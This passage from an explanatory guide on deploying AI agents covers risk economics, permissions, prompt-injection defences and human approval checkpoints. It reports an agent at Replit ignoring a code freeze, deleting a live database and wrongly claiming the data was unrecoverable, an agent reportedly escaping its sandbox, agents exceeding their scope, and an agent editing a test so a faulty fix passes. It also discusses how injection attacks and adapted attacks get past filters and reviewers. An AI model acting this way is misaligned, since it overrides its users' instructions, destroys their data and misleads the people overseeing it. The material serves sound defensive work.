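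This is why reversibility matters. If the retailer holds each outgoing payment for a day so that staff can cancel a wrong one, an error that would have cost $20,000 might cost $50. That would raise the acceptable error rate 400-fold, and it is far easier than making the agent 400 times more accurate.

Checking the agent's work helps less than one might expect. Suppose the company adds a $10 review to each decision where an error costs $20,000, and the agent still errs 1% of the time. After paying for the review, the company keeps $9 of its saving per task, while errors would cost an average of $200 per task if nobody caught them. The reviewer has to catch more than 95% of them for the company to break even. Where an error costs $50, the company would spend $10 on the same review to prevent an average loss of 50 cents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the cost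 of having an agent do a task, which has to be below the wage, from the cost of verifying the result, which has to fit a separate budget, so a task can be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

The formula counts only the deployer's losses, unless the deployer chooses to include other people's. If the checkout page overcharges thousands of customers by a few cents and nobody complains, the error costs the retailer nothing.

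It also uses averages, which hide rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is an average loss of $10 per task, less than the $19 saving, but a single such loss could bankrupt a small company. A few hundred trials are also too few to estimate such a low probability. Showing that an error rate is low enough is a task for testing.

Errors can also occur together. If an agent prepares 1,000 invoices and makes independent mistakes on 1% of them, about ten will be wrong. If it takes the tax rate for all of them from one document, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average number of wrong invoices is the same, but the second case could overwhelm the staff who handle refunds. The error rate in ordinary use is also a poor guide to the risk from attacks, because an attacker who finds a working prompt injection can repeat it and will choose the most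 harmful error.

The formula's last omission is the clerk's own mistakes, and counting them favours the agent. If she makes the same $20,000 error on 0.5% of tasks, the agent can err on up to 0.595% and still be the better choice. Sometimes nobody would do the work without the agent, and leaving a tax fault for a month until an engineer is free also does harm. Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose agents took minutes to respond but were still ten times as fast as people, which mattered most where staff were scarce.

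### How two companies sort the work

Two companies' accounts in IMDA's guidance show how a deployer can make these decisions without calculating anything. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced the commercial software that handled its internal IT requests with an agent built on its own platform. Before the launch, it scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put every type into one of three tiers:

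| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

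Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Because of the safeguards, 40% of requests still need an engineer.

The three questions don't cover how often the agent is wrong. This hardly matters for the top tier, where the agent does nothing. The bottom tier depends on staff being able to correct any error later without lasting damage, which is doubtful for some of the examples. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but by then the intruder may have copied the company's files. An access request in tier 1 also looks hard to distinguish from a change to permissions in tier 3, and the agent itself decides whether to pass each request to a person.

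By Dayos's standards, the retailer's agent could trace the tax fault and perhaps draft the repair, but an engineer would have to release it.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades agents rather than tasks. It assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency, based on factors such as its permissions, the data it sees and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and higher ones go to the team responsible for the company's overall IT design, with testing where appropriate. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it will not enable the most autonomous levels until that software is in place.

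By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with other companies' software to acting inside that software, because a vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly there but hardly at all on actions that span several products. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but it also rules out jobs such as moving an order from the sales system to the finance system, where an agent might save the most time.

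A single grade for an agent hides the difference between its harmless and dangerous tasks. Grading each task separately avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to identify each incoming task. A deployer could combine the two methods by setting a maximum level of freedom for each agent and stricter rules for particular actions.

These are the companies' own accounts, and Dayos sells the platform it describes. Neither company gives an error rate or mentions a failure, so the accounts are better evidence of how to organise the decision than of how well the agents perform.

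### Whether autonomy should have an upper limit

MSD plans to allow highly autonomous agents once it has the necessary controls. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, by which they mean agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how giving up more control to an agent affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance. But mistakes compound, private data can spread further, and the agent can create processes that its guardrails do not cover. Full autonomy is a particular problem for security. If developers control what code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from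 contacting outsiders. But an agent that can write and run any code may find a way to contact them that the developers never considered.

Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. They see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify such risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues drew their list of values from product marketing, news reports and earlier research, and did not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

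Those who favour more autonomy reply that it makes agents useful. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) takes this view while accepting that autonomy brings new risks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic sells Claude Code and used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded. The staff may also have intervened less because the agent had improved, in which case better work led to the extra freedom rather than the reverse. Mitchell and colleagues do not object to partial autonomy, and these figures do not cover agents without limits.

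A different reply is that the danger depends on the setting. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, for example, can run unsupervised with little danger. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it operates in. They define five levels by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy: operating the agent directly, collaborating with it, advising it, approving its actions, and only observing.

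Anthropic's data fit this view. The company had Claude rate nearly a million tool uses by its customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Releasing bug fixes to live web applications, which the retailer wants its agent to do, scored a middling 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk, which put it among the riskier kinds of work.

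However, these scores compare different jobs, and customers may give agents the most freedom where the least can go wrong. The scores don't show what happens when the same agent gets more freedom in the same job, which is what worries Mitchell and colleagues. Both sides can be right, because the setting largely determines how much harm an error does, while autonomy makes errors more likely.

Part of the dispute is over what "fully autonomous" means. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. But on the scale Mitchell and colleagues use, the top level is a model that creates and executes new code, which coding agents do every day. An ordinary coding agent differs from the kind they oppose only as long as its limits constrain it.

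Limits on an agent's freedom sometimes fail. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what an agent's designers intended. Escapes are a difficulty for that definition too, because an agent that breaks out has more freedom than anyone chose to give it.

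The computer scientist Cal Newport would set the limit much lower. Business Standard quotes him calling it a "really bad idea" to let software carry out plans written by a language model, because the model's output is unpredictable even when nothing malicious is going on. That would rule out the retailer's agent. His view seems too strict when a mistake costs $50, since even a quite unpredictable agent can then be worth using, but he has a much better case when a mistake costs $20,000.

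For a deployer, the most useful part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that an agent should not be able to widen its own permissions or switch off its own controls. If it can, the deployer no longer knows what the worst error could be, and any estimate of *L* is worthless. Their title raises the broader question of whether to forbid the development of such agents, which is for governments to decide.

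### How much freedom companies give their agents

Most agents in use are far from fully autonomous. HFS Research (2026) and the IT company Infosys surveyed 500 large organisations and found that 60% used even their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that 90% of retailers, 85% of construction firms and every wholesaler limited agents to looking up information, so a retailer that lets an agent change its live website is unusual.

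People who work with agents report similar habits. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals and found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Pan and colleagues found, using data from 2025, that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible and that a person was involved in some way in 73%, which it regards as an upper bound.

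Some companies have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, including 32% who already allowed it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The two surveys had different respondents, all volunteers, and the August survey had only 140. But the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among those with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so a change in the mix of job roles does not fully explain the decline.

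Other surveys suggest much less restraint. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders polled by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. In Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said agents played some part in decisions.

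The last figure fits the cautious surveys, because an agent that only looks up sales data still plays some part in a decision about prices. The 41% is harder to explain. Senior leaders may have a different idea of what their agents do from the engineers who built them, and both groups may be unaware of some agents. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) found that 52% of AI projects within departments had no formal approval or oversight. Several of these surveys also come from companies that sell AI software or advice, and so have an interest in the answers. Together, the surveys support the claim that most organisations closely restrict agents in work they have formally approved, but they provide much less evidence about agents that employees have set up for themselves.

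### Accepting the risk that remains

Even after a deployer has chosen a suitable task and limited the agent's freedom, some risk remains, known as residual risk. IMDA expects this in every deployment and asks the organisation to decide whether it can tolerate it. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey in which about two-thirds of organisations had seen an agent go beyond what they intended.

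The World Economic Forum advises organisations to write down the benefit they expect from an agent before they commit to it, so that they can compare that benefit with the cost of supervising the agent. It also suggests starting with work where errors are minor and reversible, and where people already agree on what a good result looks like.

The retailer might let its agent read the code, reproduce faults and write repairs, but leave releasing them to an engineer. One remaining risk is that the engineer approves a bad repair because the agent has altered the test that would have exposed it. The manager who owns the deployment should record how much such a mistake could cost, who would pay, and what would lead the retailer to reconsider its decision.

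She can accept a loss on the company's behalf, because the company also gets the savings. Customers who pay the wrong tax get little or none of the savings, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk. If much of the remaining harm would fall on them, making money on average is not a good enough reason to go ahead, and the retailer should first restrict the agent further or make sure it can find and refund everyone affected.

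## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

The retailer has decided to let its agent write repairs but not release them. This decision has little effect until somebody builds it into the accounts, tools and networks the agent uses. The first step is to give the agent its own identity, because the company cannot restrict an agent whose actions look the same as an employee's.

### Identity and permissions

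Giving an agent an employee's password is the quickest way to connect it to a company's systems, but the logs then record both of them under the same name. If an engineer shares her password, the logs will show that she changed the tax rate even if the agent did it, and the company cannot cut off the agent without locking her out too. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, for instance with a secret key that no other agent holds. A central register should list every agent, its permissions and the person or department that answers for it. The company's records should also show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person.

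IMDA's rule of thumb for permissions is that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, people could use the agent to get around the company's rules. For example, if the coding agent can still read the payroll database because it once repaired a fault there, an employee who cannot open the payroll could ask the agent for a colleague's salary. Computer scientists call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy", a term Norm Hardy introduced in 1988.

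The retailer can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the agent's role and the employee's own permissions cover it. IMDA also recommends that permissions expire when the task or session ends and that agents be unable to pass them on. If the payroll access had ended with the repair, the employee's request would have failed.

### Tools, surroundings and spending

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The coding agent has to read the checkout code and run tests, but it can do both without seeing customer records. IMDA notes that a coding assistant with current software documentation may not need to search the web either. Removing web search will sometimes leave the agent without an answer, but it closes a common route for prompt injection.

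Limits on data can also prevent accidental errors. IMDA's guidance describes a company, Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires. The agent gave wrong answers when it drew on expired documents, so the team labelled each document with its version and expiry date and used software to pass on only the current ones. A similar filter could have kept the outdated 7% tax rate from reaching the retailer's agent.

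An agent that runs code also needs an isolated environment. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance on a popular open-source agent, recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. Containers, a common, lightweight way to separate programs, may not be enough alone because they share the core of the computer's operating system and a program can escape from them. The off switch, network rules and logs should be on a separate system that the agent cannot change.

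The retailer can control which outside services the agent contacts by sending all the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that checks each request against an approved list and records it. The proxy can also keep the agent's passwords. The agent sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. An attacker who fools the agent then cannot make it reveal the database password, because the agent never had it. An approved email service can still deliver a stolen file to anyone, so the retailer may have to restrict the recipients too.

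Caps on how much an agent can spend and how often it can act limit the damage from whatever gets past the other controls. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50, at most 20 an hour, and someone reviews them every eight hours. It can wrongly pay out at most $50 × 20 × 8, or $8,000, between reviews. Without the hourly limit, it could issue thousands of refunds in that time, each within the $50 cap. The drawback is that when a real pricing fault leads more than 20 customers to request refunds in an hour, some have to wait.

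### The Replit incident

An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when a rule exists only as an instruction. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. SaaStr's account of the incident gives this sequence:

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. He repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code.
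2. About nine days into the project, the agent received empty results from a database query and ran commands that deleted the live database. It held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.
3. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.
4. He restored it anyway. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Many reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible but false explanation of its actions.

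The missing limit was a separation between development and live data. Replit used one database for both, so an agent that needed to experiment while building the app could also destroy live data. SaaStr says it never imagined that the two shared a database, so it could hardly have restricted access it didn't know about. That left Replit, as the system provider, in the best position to prevent the accident.

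Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company separated the development and live databases, made it easier to restore earlier versions and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

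According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change it, so developers must correct live records by hand. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over when the developer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the developer's approval. Under the older arrangement, some copied apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

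### Instructions, software limits and filters

Lemkin's eleven warnings were only part of the text the model had read, and such text can make an action less likely but not impossible. A permission check runs outside the model and applies the same rule whatever the model has read. If the database rejects every deletion from the agent's account, a deletion will fail whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, forgot them or followed an attacker's. IMDA therefore prefers fixed limits in software, especially for high-risk actions, and adds that instructions in prompts tend to vary between users.

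Software rules can enforce only what somebody can define in advance. A rule can stop a refund above $50, but no simple rule can identify every abusive message or misleading explanation to a customer. For risks like these, IMDA considers a model-based filter more effective. Such a filter uses a second model to judge what the agent reads or is about to do. It can recognise problems that nobody listed, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. The retailer could use a fixed limit on refunds and a filter on its replies to customers.

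### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, including salaries, compulsory contributions, expense claims and the final payment. According to IMDA's guidance, the head of human resources begins each month by issuing a digital credential that is valid only for that payroll. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, which expenses are allowed and up to what amount, and the maximum total for the bank transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin.

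Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that other software cannot read, and all calculations that use them happen there. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why an item needs attention, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal a salary.

Suppose base salaries total $500,000 and the margin is 5%, so the ceiling is $525,000. A doctored expense claim leads the agent to request a transfer of $600,000. The protected environment checks the request against the credential, blocks it before it reaches the bank, and logs the attempt. Nothing written in the expense claim can change that check.

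A false claim for $300 could still get through if it meets the expense rules and keeps the total below $525,000. A smaller margin would leave less room for fraud but would block more legitimate payments in a month with high expenses. If the head of human resources mistyped the ceiling, the hardware would still enforce it. Terminal 3, which sells this kind of technology, does not say how often the system blocks a payment or lets through a wrong one.

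### OpenClaw's default settings

Terminal 3 decided what to allow before each payroll run, whereas OpenClaw, released in November 2025, allowed most actions by default. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people control through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and it became popular largely because it needed little setup. IMDA explains that, by default, it has the same privileges as the account that installs it. It can open any file that the user can, including stored passwords and access keys. In a shared channel, it may act on instructions from anyone who can post there.

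Users can also add "skills", files of instructions and code that other people publish. By February 2026, security researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace. By late April, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical.

IMDA's May 2026 guidance mostly recommends the opposite of the defaults. It favors several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, and warns against using administrator accounts or installing OpenClaw on a computer that holds sensitive data. It also advises users to restrict who can send the agent messages and to install only skills whose code or origin they can check. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gives much the same advice.

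IMDA acknowledges that this makes the assistant less helpful, since broad access lets it handle many tasks. IMDA asks users to accept the extra risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a setting.

### What defences against prompt injection cost

Researchers judge a defence against prompt injection by the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. They need both measures because a defence could block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything at all.

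Taking away tools an agent doesn't need can make attacks less likely to succeed with little loss of usefulness. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences, alone and combined, on simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Without a defence, the agent completed 80% of its tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. The best simple combination marked where outside text began and ended, and restricted the agent's tools. It cut successful attacks to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of its tasks. On two other models, the same combination lowered task completion by about 15 percentage points.

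A stack of four defences stopped every attack in the main test, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, compared with about half on the other two models. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences that interfered with one another. In a related test, one defence marked outside text by adding characters to it, which turned the file number "3" into a name that matched no file. The stack of four gave no more protection than the pair against attacks tailored to each combination, with 8% succeeding in both cases. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

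Restricting tools works best against attacks that divert the agent to a different job, which often requires a tool the original job does not. An attacker can instead corrupt the job itself, for instance with false information about how much the shop owes a customer. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this kind of attack at Amazon on five models, with these average results:

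| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's isolator | A model removes suspicious text before the agent reads it | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent | Software checks each action against a policy that a model writes | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Software tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones only from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

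Progent hardly helped because a refund of the wrong amount uses the same tool as a correct one. In a closer study of two of the models, it blocked only 8 of 116 attempted harmful actions. The model-based filter did much better. It fully removed about 80% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only about 30% of those that misstated facts or how to interpret them. Software limits are therefore most reliable for blocking actions an agent should never take, and offer much less protection when the action is legitimate but its details are wrong.

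CaMeL is the clearest example of security by design, but estimates of how much it reduces task completion vary widely. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Chen and colleagues measured 30% with CaMeL and 80% without it. The reduction probably depends on the model, who writes the security policies, and how often a task requires the agent to take an amount or a recipient from what it reads.

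The break-even calculation used for automation can also show when a defence is worth the tasks it leaves undone. In the earlier example, a clerk's work costs $20 per task. With CaMeL, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' test would leave 82 more tasks out of every 100 for the clerk, at a cost of $1,640. If one task in 100 contains an attack, CaMeL prevents 0.157 successful attacks per 100 tasks, so a successful attack would have to cost more than $10,000 on average to justify using it. That could make sense for large, irreversible payments, but a company that needs this much protection may do better with a fixed workflow.

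Some newer designs may avoid the trade-off. *AgentSys* (2026), which isolates parts of an agent's memory, reports that 0.78% of attacks succeeded and that the agent completed about 64% of its tasks, slightly more than it did without the defense. The developers ran this test themselves, on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

A filter that stops a fixed set of attacks may still miss attacks adapted to it. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that a model-based filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 54.5% to zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks adapted to the defence, tested another filter, PIGuard, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The model already resisted more than 90% of fixed attacks without the filter. PIGuard stopped the remaining fixed attacks, but 8.2% of the adapted attacks still worked, and the filter cut task success from 89.5% to 54.4%.

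A defence can also make a model ignore text that it should process. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) examined cases in which an undefended model had obeyed an injected command. With a defence called SecAlign, the model handled the text properly in 54% of these cases and ignored it in 37%. With another, DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. At the retailer, an agent that ignores part of a fault report might miss the sentence that explains the fault.

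Even a few extra lines of security instructions affect task success unpredictably. In *INFUSE* (2026), such instructions raised one model's success on a set of difficult tasks by 42.4 percentage points and lowered another's by 16.9. A deployer therefore cannot rely on published averages and has to measure both attacks and task success with its own model and tasks.

Specific requests can also make attacks less likely to succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended model succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the request specified everything. An employee who asks the agent to "correct the sales tax rate to 8%" gives an attacker less opportunity to influence its actions than one who asks it to "deal with the fault reports". But the first employee has to find out the right rate herself, which is part of the work she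 wanted the agent to do.

### Agents that serve several people or create other agents

Most access control systems assume that each account belongs to one person, whose permissions rarely change. IMDA acknowledges that agents fit this model badly and that the problem has no settled solution.

Suppose an accountant and an intern share an agent in a chat channel, and only the accountant may see salaries. If the agent has the accountant's permissions, the intern can get salaries by asking it. If it has only the permissions they share, the accountant cannot use it for work that involves salaries. Checking the permissions of whoever made the latest request may not keep salaries from the intern, because the agent's memory may still contain those it looked up earlier for the accountant.

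The safest solution for now is to use separate agents with separate memories. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's guidance, gives the agent that answers outsiders' questions its own memory, which the company's internal agents fill with selected information. Separating agents loses some of the benefit of a shared agent, which can connect what different teams are doing.

Limits are harder to enforce when agents can create other agents. If the coding agent starts three helpers, and each of those starts three more, the retailer has 13 agents working on one request. The last nine need some access to do their work, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that an agent cannot pass on its permissions. The logs must connect every agent to the employee who made the original request, and an engineer who stops the first agent needs to be sure that the other 12 stop too. If each agent has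 its own $500 spending cap, the group can spend $6,500.

A cautious deployer can limit how many helper agents an agent may start, make the whole group share one budget, and have a central system issue each helper a new, narrower permission that expires when the task ends. This is easier when all the agents run on the deployer's own systems. When a helper belongs to another company, the deployer has to trust that company's account of who the agent is and what it may do, and common standards for this are still being developed. Meanwhile, companies are extending existing identity systems to agents, but IMDA notes that these systems usually fix permissions in advance, while an agent may need different access at each step of a job. A deployer that cannot grant access step by step must either give the agent too much at the start or interrupt it to ask a person.

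## Keeping people in charge without asking them to approve everything

A human checkpoint is a point at which an agent must stop until a person approves its next action. Putting one before every action quickly takes more time than people can spare, even if it seems cautious. Suppose the retailer's coding agent takes 400 actions a day and an engineer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. She would spend 200 minutes a day on approvals. If only a tenth of the actions had checkpoints, she would spend 20 minutes a day, or 80 if she took two minutes over each.

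One busy team could easily reach 400 actions. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports data from the security company BeyondTrust, whose customers' coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in response to 132,000 prompts. That is nearly ten commands per prompt, so about 40 prompts would produce 400 actions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

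### Why reviewers miss dangerous actions

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

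In a trial described in the August article, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no damage, but the testers did not know that. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. Early in a session about 17% refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

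The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at the retailer would. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check. But people miss threats even when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew the game was testing them. Threats are rare in ordinary work, which makes it harder to stay alert.

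Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Unlike a tired reviewer, who may not read a request at all, a biased reviewer may read it carefully and still give the agent's view too much weight. Expertise does not reliably prevent this. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

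In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the effect with agents. They asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

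Since both options were defensible, the analysts were not wrong to agree, and the trial did not measure how often they would have accepted a bad option. But if the agent's preference comes from a coin flip and the expert adopts it, her signature is weak evidence that she judged the options independently.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so these developers may be guarding against harmful code but not harmful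 actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The survey relies on developers' own accounts and does not explain this difference, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make reviewers careful.

### How people supervise agents in practice

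Many users respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

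Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they worked this way. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An engineer who steps in while an agent is rewriting the wrong file can restore the old version, but stepping in doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

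Agents can also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments, so these questions should supplement a deployer's checkpoints rather than replace them.

Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that governments should not require a person to approve every action. The company benefits from lighter rules, but the studies of fatigue support it on this point. A law that requires human oversight achieves little if people can comply by clicking "approve" without thinking.

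### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA recommends requiring approval for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual for the agent. Users may add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. For the retailer, irreversible actions include emailing customers and permanently deleting records. A release to the live checkout is high-stakes even though an engineer can reverse it. An unusual action might be opening a payroll file or editing a test that the agent's own code has just failed.

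These categories can be small. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, about three of the retailer's 400 daily actions would be irreversible, which would leave 37 checkpoints for high-stakes and unusual actions.

It also helps to ask people to approve larger units of work. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The gap does not reflect attention alone, because plans leave more room for differences of taste. But an engineer can judge "correct the rate in the tax table, then run all the tests" more easily than the 30 commands that carry it out. She could approve the plan at the start and the release at the end, while the agent works in an isolated environment in between. IMDA reports that after an early trial of coding agents, GovTech,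 the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced the burden on approvers by letting some commands run in isolated environments without constant requests.

A second model can check some of the remaining actions. Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August, uses one to block actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. In Anthropic's trial, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

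The automated check did less well in an earlier test, where Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, often because it treated a vague request as permission. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is a better solution than constant approval but wants independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

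*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes a similar division but takes a more radical position. It argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review, and that people should concentrate on lasting design decisions, critical security code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agent was never given. The tax rate could fall into the last group if only the finance department knows it has changed.

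Checkpoints cannot catch everything, however well the retailer chooses them. When the agent read an out-of-date document and saved the 7% rate in its notes, neither step was irreversible or unusual. Errors that build up through ordinary steps like these are one reason to combine checkpoints with automated monitoring.

### What an approval request should show

A reviewer with two minutes needs to see what will change, who it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, instead of sending long logs. For the tax repair, the engineer might see this:

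- **Change:** sales tax at checkout goes from 8% to 7%.
- **Source:** a rate document that expired last year.
- **Tests:** all pass, but the agent changed one of them to expect 7%.
- **If wrong:** the old page can be back in minutes, but every customer charged in the meantime will need a correction.

She would probably refuse because of the second and third lines. A request that said only "Tax fault fixed, all tests pass. Release?" would be shorter and just as easy to approve, but it would leave out both problems.

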